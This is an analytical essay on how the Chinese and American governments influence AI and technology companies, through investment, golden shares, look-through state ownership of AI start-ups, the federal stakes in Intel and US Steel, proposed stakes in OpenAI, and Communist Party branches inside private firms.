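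Later events fit the property-rights argument better. Private venture capital in China collapsed after 2021, during the campaign against technology companies. According to Rhodium's 2024 study, government-led funds supplied 41 percent of the capital in Chinese investment funds in 2023, up from 30 percent in 2020. Including state-owned companies, the figure was 78 percent. The campaign probably contributed to the collapse, but it was not the only cause, since a property slump and worsening relations with Washington came in the same years.

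Market size also explains a good deal of the difference in investment. Chinese cloud companies invest almost as much relative to their cloud revenue as American ones do, with capital spending at 111 percent of that revenue over the four quarters to June 2026, against 119 percent for the American companies, according to estimates from the investment bank Jefferies reported by 金融界 in *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). Rhodium put the yearly revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together report. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said "we simply can't afford to train the largest models".

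American companies can also borrow more easily. Five of the largest raised a net $163 billion from debt in the first half of 2026, mainly through long-term bonds, while Chinese AI companies have relied on bank loans and share sales. The American bond market is deep partly because courts enforce contracts, which supports North and Weingast's argument, but also in large part because of worldwide demand for dollars.

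The American government holds down Chinese investment through export controls. Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it could not get enough chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and Moonshot warned that losing access could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report on AI financing, nevertheless expects a shortage of money to constrain China more than a shortage of chips in the long run.

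The political model therefore seems to be one of several causes, and perhaps not the largest. An unconstrained China might still invest less than the United States, but there is no good reason to think it would invest only a sixth as much.

### When companies do not need the government

Private investors put money where they expect a return, which may not be where the state urgently needs it. In 2020 the American government had to pay for vaccines in advance through Operation Warp Speed, and China's chip funds exist because private investors would not have built that industry alone. Some Chinese writers think private investors underfund AI too. China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* quotes one who calls AI a slow and expensive investment whose benefits go largely to others, and who says that China's state banks and funds can supply the "patient capital" it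 needs. American spending on AI in 2026 counts against this view, at least while investors remain enthusiastic.

State money also lets officials influence what companies build. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, state investors have led some of the industry's largest financing rounds, and the terms they attach shape its products. Beijing has some influence over private companies' budgets too. Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance raised its planned 2026 capital spending by at least 25 percent and gave domestic chips a larger share, partly in response to Beijing's call.

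A government in a market economy has to accept that companies can refuse it, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms. A contract also matters less to a richer company. A new contract worth $1 billion a year would add less than 1 percent to the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials may also hesitate to punish a company whose fall would hurt the public's savings. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Fortune that if the big technology companies sneeze, "the rest of the market would catch pneumonia".

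But wealth also makes these companies easier to pressure once they have invested it in data centres. The economist Raymond Vernon, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), described how oil and mining companies negotiated good terms before they invested abroad and lost their bargaining power once the wells and mines were in the ground. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in American data centres cannot easily move them either. It needs permits, electricity and export licences, and Washington can withhold some of these without touching the company's property. If Washington used that power freely, companies that had already built data centres would be more likely to obey, but investors would have to consider the risk of such pressure before paying for new ones.

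## The view that Washington and Beijing are becoming alike

Since 2025 many commentators have doubted that Washington and Beijing treat companies differently, an assumption shared by people who argue for command and people who argue for markets. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal columnist Greg Ip published *The U.S. Marches Toward State Capitalism With American Characteristics*, a title that plays on the Chinese phrase "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Ip thought Washington had begun to guide the decisions of companies that are private in name. President Trump had just demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, had agreed to give Washington 15 percent of certain sales to China. The government was also due to receive a golden share, a small holding with special rights such as a veto, in the steelmaker US Steel. Ip did not think the United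 States had gone as far as China, or even Russia, Brazil and, at times, France.

Academics made similar arguments within weeks. Curtis Milhaupt and another law professor, Angela Huyue Zhang, described Trump's deals as "lawless state capitalism" in the Taipei Times (2025). Milhaupt's 2015 article with Zheng had questioned how much ownership explains about China. Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* offered a formal definition in which the government acts as an activist investor, a broker of deals and a rentier that collects payments for access to the American market. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *How China Won* that having failed to change China, "Washington is now acting more like Beijing".

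Much of the evidence concerns federal shareholdings. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts every stake the government announces. *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026) put the total at 12 companies in February 2026, and *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026) put it at 40 by 23 October. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) uses Cato's total and argues that these purchases, unlike past bailouts, are "bids for control" with no plan to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations keeps its own count, *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, which listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion by July.

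Most of these companies are in industries such as mining, chips, nuclear power and quantum computing, but politicians and executives have discussed doing the same with AI developers. In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case from the left (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By July, OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake.

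For China, the claim is that Beijing now depends on private founders for its best models, as Washington does. This is true of the five leading start-ups, but it is weak evidence of change, since private companies had more freedom in the 2000s than they do now. Most of the recent change has therefore been on the American side.

### Tools, deciders and restraints

Two governments can become alike in their tools, such as shareholdings and licences, in who decides to use those tools, and in the restraints that allow a company, a court or the voters to stop a government from using them. People who write about convergence often give examples of tools but draw conclusions about all three.

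Several of the tools the two governments use now look similar. The Daily Economy's *Is This Even Capitalism Anymore?* noted that Washington acquired its golden share in US Steel around the time American officials were arguing with Beijing over a 1 percent golden share in ByteDance. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, reported in July that Beijing seemed to be moving towards limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, which would mirror recent American measures.

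| Tool | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Golden share | US Steel | ByteDance |
| Ordinary minority stakes | Intel, MP Materials (rare earths) and others | Chip companies, AI start-ups and many listed companies |
| Control of the chip trade between the two countries | Charges Nvidia and AMD for permission to sell | Blocked purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip |
| Limits on foreign access to the best AI models | Recent measures, as of July 2026 | Under discussion in July 2026 |

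But governments of very different kinds use the same tools. Sandler points out that Belgium, France, Ireland and Britain all have public funds that invest in strategic industries, and nobody takes this as evidence that a ruling party controls their courts. China also borrowed heavily from American business methods after 1978 without giving up party rule. A writer who has lived in Shanghai since 2008 makes this point in an essay carried by Magzter, and adds that the United States has recently begun to borrow from China. Similarly, the American government can presumably buy shares in companies without the president gaining the powers of a Chinese general secretary.

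The similar instruments also serve different purposes. The terms of the US Steel share protect workers' pay, block a move of the headquarters and require new investment. Milhaupt and Zhang read them as a favour to the steelworkers' union, whose support matters to politicians who need votes. The Chinese Communist Party faces no competitive elections, so it has less reason to want such terms and more reason to want influence over what a media platform publishes.

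Some critics also object to calling both countries "state capitalist." *The Term "State Capitalism" Wrongly Equates Freedom With Dictatorship*, an essay on the Ayn Rand Institute's site New Ideal, argues that a country with due process and political freedom would be the opposite of China on the most important political questions, no matter what its government owned. Lincicome prefers "state corporatism" for the United States. The New Ideal essay is right that the label hides these restraints on government, but the label is still useful for describing how a state takes part in markets, which is what it was coined to do.

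### Who decides

There is some evidence that fewer and more senior officials now make decisions in the United States. Sandler contrasts the Trump deals with the Biden administration's programmes for chips and clean energy, in which Congress wrote the law and companies competed for support under published rules. Now the president and cabinet members often bargain with one company at a time. In July 2026 the Cato Institute listed the areas where Trump exercises this kind of discretion, including contracts, tariffs, export licences, merger approvals, permits and subsidies.

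The American system is still far from a party hierarchy. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby (2026) counted 17 stakes by the Commerce Department, seven by Defense, six by the International Development Finance Corporation and two by Energy, with no single body in charge. Sandler describes the government as a set of "balkanized fiefdoms" that copy one another's creative readings of the law. Chinese ministries compete too, but the party has permanent authority over them, whereas an American president serves at most two terms.

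The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, goes furthest in arguing that the two governments are becoming alike. *Trump Brings China-Style Authoritarianism to America* argues that the administration makes companies' independence conditional on political alignment, and cites reports that officials give companies loyalty ratings. If the reports are accurate, American companies face a demand for loyalty similar to the one Chinese companies face. However, an American company can hope to outlast the administration, while a Chinese company cannot hope to outlast the Communist Party.

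For AI, the more important resemblance may be that private interests can influence the state in both countries. Rapley (2025) argues that America's richest people use the openness of a democratic state to shape its power and limit competition. Milhaupt and Zheng describe similar state capture in China. According to the Cato Institute's July account, Trump tracks which companies have donated, and his fundraiser sometimes sits in on his meetings with executives. This kind of influence also makes OpenAI's offer of a stake to the government hard to classify. Sam Altman, its chief executive, says the offer is meant to share AI's gains with the public, but Mallaby mentions other possible motives, such as winning over the president or securing contracts. A company that gives the government shares to influence it may end up with more control over the government than the government has over it.

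### What can stop it

Those who reject convergence point mainly to restraints on the American government. American companies can sue it, as Anthropic did after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose product might endanger federal systems. Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another. Elections can remove the officials who made a deal, and journalists and researchers can publish what they find. Sandler is free after publishing an essay whose title asks whether the American state is a "thug", while Ren Zhiqiang, a Chinese property developer who mocked Xi, is in prison.

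These restraints are real, but they have done little to slow the equity deals. Milhaupt and Zhang noted in September 2025 that Congress had approved none of that summer's interventions and that nobody had challenged them in court, even though several looked unlawful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for example, forbids the government to charge fees for export licences. Sandler expected a shareholder, competitor or taxpayer to sue eventually. But the companies that accepted the deals, which have the best claims, have little reason to sue because they benefit or are afraid, and American courts usually turn away people who object only as taxpayers.

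Elections may change who holds the stakes without ending the practice. In August 2026 investors saw the midterm elections as a risk to the government's positions, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Government Equity Stakes Face Election Risks* (2026), and Democrats went on to win both houses of Congress. But some Democrats want a permanent body to hold such investments. Daleep Singh, who advised President Biden on international economics, said in January 2026 that industrial policy is "here to stay." On the Republican side, Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) reported on a bill to write the practice into law. A statute would make the stakes more durable. It would also subject them to rules, as Sandler recommends, and in that respect the United States would move closer to France than to China.

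The press also has trouble tracking the U.S. government's investments. Stakes in unlisted companies such as Vulcan Elements have no public securities filings, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). Outsiders have still been able to compile and publish two rival counts while criticising the policy.

Another reply is that American interventions are separate bargains that leave no lasting political presence inside the company. Earlier stakes were temporary, and CEPA's *US Explores State Capitalism* notes that the government sold its holdings in the car makers once they had restructured. Klaassen's point about the missing exit plan weakens this reply, because shares can outlast the president who bought them. But the investment bank Jefferies, in *When Washington Takes a Stake*, describes nearly all the new stakes as deliberately passive on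 governance, with US Steel the exception. The government of 2029 could therefore inherit a large portfolio without having representatives inside most of the companies.

Defenders of the old distinction also argue that China's private founders operate with the state's permission, while American founders have rights. A Foreign Affairs article summarised in ThinkTankWeekly's *Autocracy 2.0* (2026) calls China's approach "smart authoritarianism", in which the state selectively relaxes political control to encourage innovation. Officials can tighten that control again. *Party-State Capitalism* (Kardon and Rithmire, 2025) suggests they might do so because the party finds markets useful for governing but dislikes the instability they create. The campaign against technology companies after 2020 showed how quickly officials can restrict what founders are allowed to do.

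### Whether a known hierarchy is easier to live with

The best answer to these replies is that the United States does have stronger restraints, but they may do little to help a company plan when the government acts deal by deal, without a statute. In April 2025, for example, Washington barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, citing national security. In August it allowed the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By December it had cleared the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful, for approved Chinese customers, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Dalibor Rohac, who recounts this in Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism*, says the White House has gained leverage over Silicon Valley that "no federal statute ever conferred".

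After its deal with Washington, Intel warned investors that "it is difficult to foresee all the potential consequences" of having the government as a large shareholder. MP Materials told its investors that a court or a later government might declare its agreement with the Pentagon void. Washington Monthly's *Industrial Policy, Trump Style* (2025) describes businesses trying to guess what the president wants, and contrasts this with China's decades of steady industrial planning. In Briefly's *A cultural revolution?*, a woman who moved to the United States in 2025 after nearly a decade in Shanghai said, "In China, I knew where the line was," and described herself as standing on "shifting sands" in America.

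Her remark was about what an individual can safely say, and it doesn't transfer easily to companies. Chinese executives know who has the final say but can badly misjudge the decision, as Jack Ma did before Ant's share sale. Milhaupt and Zhang list periodic crackdowns among the defects of China's own system, along with corruption and waste. Pearson and colleagues think the party benefits from leaving private owners unsure where they stand. So it is easier in China to predict who will decide, and perhaps which political subjects to avoid, but probably not which business will next attract official anger. The worst that can happen to an owner is also much worse there.

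Because the US government uses its power unpredictably, executives cannot tell which favour will matter next month, so they have a reason to be agreeable on everything. Vague power may therefore stop more behaviour than a clear rule would. But the vagueness also makes it harder for the government to get a company to build something, because, as Milhaupt and Zhang warn, it can put investors off.

How much this constrains a company depends on what it needs from Washington. Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, refused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's demand for control. DeHaven (2026), in *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*, observes that refusing gets harder when the government holds a permit the company needs or money it has been promised. The largest AI developers are in that position. In June the Cato Institute argued that a "voluntary" sale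 of their shares to the government could not take place on ordinary market terms, because the government can affect their costs, markets and future growth.

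## Whether government shareholdings bring control

Both governments now own shares in many technology companies, and people who think Washington and Beijing are becoming alike point to this first. Company charters and shareholder agreements can separate a share's powers, such as votes and vetoes, from its claim on profits. For example, a state-owned investor has a veto at ByteDance with a 1 percent stake, while the American government holds nearly 10 percent of Intel and has promised to vote as the board recommends.

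### Golden shares in Chinese internet companies

A Chinese golden share is usually a stake in a subsidiary. Large Chinese internet groups often have a parent company abroad, in which foreign investors hold shares, and a mainland company that holds the licences and employs the staff. The state buys about 1 percent of the mainland company, whose charter then gives the new shareholder rights that an ordinary 1 percent stake would not carry. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state buyers to ask for at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content.

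More is known about the ByteDance case than most because the Financial Times obtained company documents for a 2023 report. In April 2021, three state groups paid 2 million yuan for 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the group's main Chinese unit. One was a fund connected to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). At that price, the whole unit would have been worth 200 million yuan, or about $31 million, when investors valued ByteDance at well over $100 billion, so the state clearly did not pay a market price.

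The three groups hold their stake through WangTouZhongwen, a company that can nominate one of the unit's three directors. Its first nominee was Wu Shugang, a party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. The charter gave Wu a vote on business strategy, investment plans, mergers, the distribution of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote the nominee on some of these matters, but not on content, because the company needs the nominee's approval to appoint or dismiss its editor in chief, who acts as its chief censor. The nominee also chairs a "content safety committee" or chooses its chair, and can call a board meeting at any time.

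On 4 January 2023, an entity under the CAC's investment fund bought 1 percent of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, an Alibaba subsidiary. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the regulator wanted tighter control over content at Youku, a video service, and UCWeb, a web browser. The subsidiary appointed a new director, Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. The state had bought similar stakes in units of Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, and Kuaishou, a short-video company.

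All of these are media and content businesses, and the strongest rights in the ByteDance charter concern what the public sees. Those rights could matter for a chatbot if the same unit ran it. They give the state no special say over which models a group trains or which chips it buys. On those decisions, Wu had one vote in three.

The CAC could already punish a platform for what it published, so the golden share mostly gave it earlier information and a say before decisions were final. Companies seem to think this matters. In early 2023 Tencent was pressing for a state body from its home city of Shenzhen to take its golden share, rather than the Beijing fund that had bought into ByteDance and Alibaba, and executives at the streaming service Bilibili wanted a Shanghai body. They would hardly have lobbied over who the shareholder was if they expected it to do nothing, though they may also have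 hoped for a friendly local backer. The purchases continued as Beijing was retreating from the campaign of fines and sanctions against technology companies that had scared off foreign investors. Officials probably saw small stakes as a quieter way to stay involved.

### State money in the AI start-ups

In the five leading AI start-ups, by contrast, state money usually comes through investment funds. To find it, WireScreen started with the public register of each mainland company in August 2026, looked up the owners of every shareholder listed, and kept tracing each owner's owners until it reached people or government bodies. Multiplying the stakes along each chain gives the look-through ownership. If a fund owns 10 percent of a start-up and a city's finance bureau supplied a quarter of the fund's money, the city's look-through stake is 2.5 percent.

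Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8 percent, a growth fund holds 11.8 percent and a technology-innovation fund holds 4 percent. The rest belongs to a Tencent vehicle and nine other individuals and partnerships. No government body is on the list. But when WireScreen followed the funds and partnerships back to their investors, it found eighteen government bodies with a combined 18.1 percent:

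| Government body | Look-through share of Moonshot's Beijing company |
|---|---|
| National Council for Social Security Fund (the national pension fund) | 7.4% |
| Shenzhen finance bureau | 2.7% |
| Central government's agency for state-owned assets | 1.3% |
| Yangzhou city government | 1% |
| Shanghai's agency for state-owned assets | 0.8% |
| Thirteen other provincial, city and district bodies | 0.1% to 0.6% each |

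A fund's manager normally votes the fund's shares, so these percentages measure the investors' financial interest rather than their votes. The pension fund's 7.4 percent may give it no more say over Moonshot's models than an American teacher has over a company in their pension fund's portfolio. The eighteen bodies also answer to different levels of government, and the filings contain no sign that they act together.

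Even if they did, Yang would still hold a majority. Chinese law requires a two-thirds vote to change a limited company's charter or merge it, so shareholders with more than a third of the votes could block those decisions. The government bodies are well short of that. WireScreen also found that state enterprises held 4.5 percent, guidance funds (government venture funds) 3.6 percent and state-linked insurers 1.8 percent. It keeps these categories separate, but even combined with the government bodies' stake they total 28 percent, which is still less than a third.

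The state holds only 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, through a national AI fund, while the founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns 81.6 percent when indirect holdings are counted. In the June 2026 financing round, Tencent and the other commercial investors reportedly accepted units without votes and agreed not to sell for five years. On those terms, the national fund is the only outside investor with a vote, though it cannot outvote Liang on anything. The vote's main value may be the information that comes with it, since Chinese law lets shareholders of a limited company read its minutes and financial reports.

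Founders also dominate the two listed companies. MiniMax has a class of shares with extra votes, which gave Yan Junjie 72.1 percent of the votes at its January 2026 listing. After a share sale in July, Yan's vehicles held only 22.7 percent of the shares but still controlled the company. At Zhipu, eight shareholders who have agreed to act together hold 30.2 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for government bodies and 3.5 percent for Tsinghua University, where the company began. StepFun is harder to assess because it has changed its legal form since Shanghai state investors and the state-owned insurer China Life joined its January 2026 funding round, and WireScreen was still waiting for the new register.

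WireScreen sells ownership data, so it has a commercial reason to make hidden stakes look important. Its Zhipu figures are the easiest for an outsider to check because it attributes them to the listing prospectus, although a source note in the same study attributes only the 30.2 percent figure to the prospectus. Moonshot has not listed and has no prospectus, and the 18.1 percent figure is WireScreen's own calculation.

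The Moonshot figures also cover only the mainland company. Like many Chinese start-ups, Moonshot was set up with a parent company abroad. The parent's share register is not public, so the filings do not show how much of the whole group the government bodies own. Chinese regulators can also change a start-up's ownership structure without holding shares in it. They have been pressing companies to abandon these foreign structures, and StepFun dismantled its own in April 2026. Moonshot is reportedly considering the same step before a Hong Kong listing.

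### What Washington bought

The American government got its largest stake in return for money it had already promised. Under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, Intel was due to receive $5.7 billion more in grants and $3.2 billion for making secure chips for the Pentagon. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the Commerce Department agreed in August 2025 to make these payments in return for 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company. The department received about two-thirds of the shares at closing. The rest went into escrow, to be released as Intel receives the Pentagon money. Intel has since issued more shares and had 5.02 billion outstanding by March 2026, according to Intel (2026), so the same holding would be about 8.6 percent.

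Intel's announcement (2025) described the government's holding as passive, with no board seat and no right to information. The government must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, except on matters that would breach the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. Its votes therefore mostly strengthen Intel's managers against other shareholders, a risk Intel disclosed to investors. The government also gave up some control to get the shares. Fortune reported that the deal removed conditions on an earlier $2.2 billion grant that had let officials reclaim money or share in profits. As a result, the government has fewer contractual remedies than before if Intel fails to meet its expectations.

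One part of the deal does constrain Intel. The government holds five-year warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. Fortune put the government's existing stake at $42 billion in July 2026, or about $97 a share, and at that price the warrants would be worth roughly $18 billion. Other shareholders would bear the cost, so the warrants strongly deter Intel from selling its majority of the foundry, without the government casting a vote.

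US Steel's golden share is much closer to the ByteDance model. The government required it as a condition of approving the $14.1 billion purchase of the company by Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025. A lawyer whom S&P Global interviewed understood that the share carried no equity and served only as "the hook to get the director". While Trump is president, certain decisions need his written consent or that of someone he designates. Under other presidents, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold this power. AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025) lists closing production plants and changing the company's name among the decisions they can veto. The companies had described the government's board seat as one for an independent director, but Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) gave it to David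 Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer.

Fortune found that some of the 40 federal stakes counted by the Cato Institute were closer to preliminary terms than to signed purchases, including nine quantum computing deals that the Commerce Department announced in a single week. The government keeps no single list of what it owns. Budget rules count share purchases as spending and largely ignore later gains, so no budget document shows the rise in the Intel stake's value. Only the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up to invest abroad, has clear legal authority to own shares. *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026) noted in August that a pending defence bill would explicitly authorise Pentagon stakes for the first time.

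SandboxAQ, which spun out of Google's parent company, is one of the few AI companies in the portfolio. It makes AI and quantum-related software, but not general-purpose models like those OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The Cato Institute reported that the Commerce Department awarded SandboxAQ $500 million for work on chip materials in return for a "minority, non-controlling" stake.

| Company | Government holding | Votes and special rights |
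|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's main Chinese unit | 1% | One of three directors; approval of the editor in chief |
| DeepSeek | 0.28% | Votes, reportedly the only outside investor that has them |
| Moonshot's Beijing company | 18.1%, all through funds and partnerships | Fund managers normally cast the votes |
| Intel | 9.9% when bought | Must usually vote with the board; warrants discourage a sale of the foundry |
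| US Steel | One golden share | One director; veto over listed decisions |
| SandboxAQ | Minority stake | Described as non-controlling |

### The proposed stakes in AI developers

Trump suggested in June 2026 that the federal government take stakes in AI developers, and spoke of making the public a "partnership in this revolution", Lichtenberg reported. Senator Bernie Sanders filed a bill that month to put half of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Half of the votes would give the government control, or very nearly, and on paper that is more than the Chinese state holds in any of the five start-ups.

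OpenAI's offer is much smaller. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks in July. At the $850 billion valuation reported in June, 5 percent would be worth about $42 billion, more than the government had paid for its entire portfolio. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give up similar stakes, and that the shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join, though Anthropic had supported the related idea of giving every citizen an investment account.

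The effect on control would depend on terms that nobody had settled. Deutscher (2026) noted in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that it was unclear whether officials would also ask for golden-share rights. If the shares went to millions of household accounts, the government would gain little more influence than it has over companies in any other savings plan. But a single share with a veto over model releases would give it a great deal of influence, even if the share had no financial value.

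The plan also lacked a legal basis. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no mechanism existed for such a stake. The idea was still a proposal when Zuckerman (2026) discussed it in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, published in the magazine Prospect. Zuckerman suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. In November, Klaassen described the government's portfolio as ranging from chips and critical minerals to quantum computers and nuclear energy. A stake in OpenAI would have been the most striking item on that list, so the deal had probably not closed by then.

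### Decisions that changed

The clearest public case of a government shareholding changing a company's decision involves US Steel's plant in Granite City, Illinois. The company shut down the plant's last working blast furnace in 2023 but kept the plant running by sending it steel slabs to process. In September 2025 it told the plant's 800 workers that the shipments would stop in November, though it would keep paying them, according to Fortune (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told the company that Trump would use the government's golden share to block the plan. On 19 September US Steel announced that it would keep supplying the plant "indefinitely".

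Even in this case, the golden share may not have caused the reversal. The White House credited its threat, as it had every reason to do, but US Steel said only that it had "found a solution" and declined to discuss the matter. Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025) also reported that the merger agreement protected Granite City until 2027, and that the steelworkers' union accused US Steel of trying to escape its commitments. The company may therefore have reversed its decision because of its earlier promise, or to avoid a fight with the administration. Still, it reversed an announced decision within weeks of the government's objection, and the golden share was the power that officials invoked.

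There was no comparable reversal at Intel, but the government's stake may have changed how it treats other companies. When Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, lobbied for a tariff exemption in August 2025, Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Apple's chips made in Intel's factories. Apple received the exemption. Ten months later Trump announced a deal between the two companies. The announcement reportedly surprised Intel's executives, and Lincicome described the deal in August 2026 as still unconfirmed. Nvidia and SpaceX have also announced partnerships with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure. The government's leverage over Apple came from the tariff, and an administration that wanted chips made in America might have favoured Intel without the stake. But the stake gives the government another reason to push customers towards Intel, because it profits when Intel does well.

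The ByteDance documents list the state's rights but do not record how its director used them, and a company that changed a plan to satisfy such a director would have little reason to announce it. The report describes one decision prompted by the state's stake and its seat on the board. In 2022 ByteDance renamed the Beijing unit Douyin Information Service. Two people briefed on the matter said that executives wanted to distance the Chinese operations, and Wu, from the group's global products. There is no sign that the state asked for the change.

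In both golden-share cases, the government got its rights because it already had power over the company. Nippon Steel needed permission for a merger, and ByteDance was dealing with a group that included a fund tied to its regulator, the CAC. But the share probably added more to Washington's power. An American government can normally use its power over a merger only once, before the deal closes, and the golden share let it keep that power afterward. The CAC never stops regulating ByteDance, so its board seat gave it more information about a company it could already punish. A golden share in OpenAI would similarly matter most for decisions that Washington has no standing legal power to block.

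## What Communist Party organisations do inside private companies

A golden share puts a state nominee on the boards of a few Chinese media and internet companies. Party organisations exist in far more companies, and the party can set one up without owning shares. A branch consists of employees who already belong to the party, and it reports to a party committee outside the company. The model comes from the army. According to Sixth Tone, a news site based in Shanghai, the fighting of the 1920s and 1930s convinced Mao Zedong that troops would obey the party more reliably if every company of soldiers had its own branch. After 1949 the party spread the model through the whole economy.

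### Forming a branch

The party's constitution requires a branch in any workplace with at least three party members, whoever owns it. A branch becomes a "general branch" at 50 members and a party committee at more than 100. Members at a company with too few for its own branch can join with members at nearby companies, as Aifang Ma (2024) explains in *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*. In Dezhou, in Shandong province, six party members from five internet companies formed a joint branch in 2020.

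The Company Law requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for the party's activities, and a 2014 notice requires them to pay for these out of management expenses. The Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect in May 2025, gives party organisations in private companies a "political guidance" role but also protects a private company's right to run its own business. Neither law gives the party branch any vote, but a company whose branch overstepped would have little recourse. NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025) criticises the new law for lacking concrete ways to hold the government to its obligations, and Ma notes that the party bodies that promote branches have never faced a legal challenge.

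Companies usually set up a party branch only after officials push for one. Most internet companies deal with a special local party committee, whose head also runs the local office of the internet regulator and is a deputy head of the local propaganda department. Because the official who asks for a branch is also responsible for policing what the company publishes, a refusal can look like defiance. Officials seldom punish a company that has an ordinary excuse, such as having nobody suitable to lead the branch, unless the company has attracted their attention.

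The branch's members elect a secretary, though a higher party body can appoint one if it decides that conditions are not right for an election. The secretary is often an executive. Chinese cyberspace regulators keep lists of important internet companies, and in 76.7 percent of the 722 companies listed by 2021, a senior manager was also the party secretary. Such secretaries have real influence in the company, but before 2012 they often put the business first. Managers can easily ignore a secretary who doesn't hold a senior post.

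### What a branch does from week to week

Branches spend much of their time on party activities, in which members study the leaders' speeches, visit sites from the war against Japan and recruit colleagues. The branch secretary hears employees' grievances and reports to the local party, which can help the company with problems such as hiring or unfair competition. Branches from different companies also hold joint events, some of which are more about business contacts than politics. Party guidance from 2012 suggests inviting the secretary to important company meetings but gives the branch no power to make decisions there.

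Branches do more in companies that publish content. The microblogging platform Weibo set up a party committee in 2015 under pressure from party bodies in Beijing and placed party members in content moderation jobs. At NetEase, which runs games and a news service, the party committee guided a team that checked news and advertising around the time of the 2017 and 2022 party congresses and made more than 200 suggestions. But NetEase's director of public affairs told interviewers in 2023 that the committee had no influence on commercial decisions.

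The party's role in staffing is more contested. From 2015, foreign companies in China reported that party representatives wanted a say in layoffs and promotions, according to CNAS's *Against Atrophy* (2019). In September 2020, the CCP Central Committee General Office's *Opinions on Strengthening the United Front Work of the Private Economy* told officials to "guide" private companies in improving how they are run. The Nation's *What's Left of Communism in China* describes guidelines that go further, claiming "decision-making power over human resources" in private companies for the party, but says it was too early to know what this would mean.

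### The difference in a state-owned company

The party has a formal role in state-owned companies. The party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them, and the party chooses the senior managers. Zeng concludes in *Corporate Governance in China* that party organisations dominate these companies' major decisions. In 2015 the party began requiring state-owned companies to write its role into their charters, and the agency that owns many of them later published a ten-clause model.

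*Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) used this campaign to study how far companies would go in adopting party clauses. It searched the filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, found 1,046 that had added party clauses between 2015 and 2018, and recorded which of the ten clauses each had adopted. About 10 percent of the state-owned companies had not complied. Nearly 6 percent of the private companies had added clauses, although the policy did not apply to them. The table shows how often each clause appeared among the companies that amended their charters.

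| Clause in the charter | State-owned companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| The company sets up a party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| The chairman is also the party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

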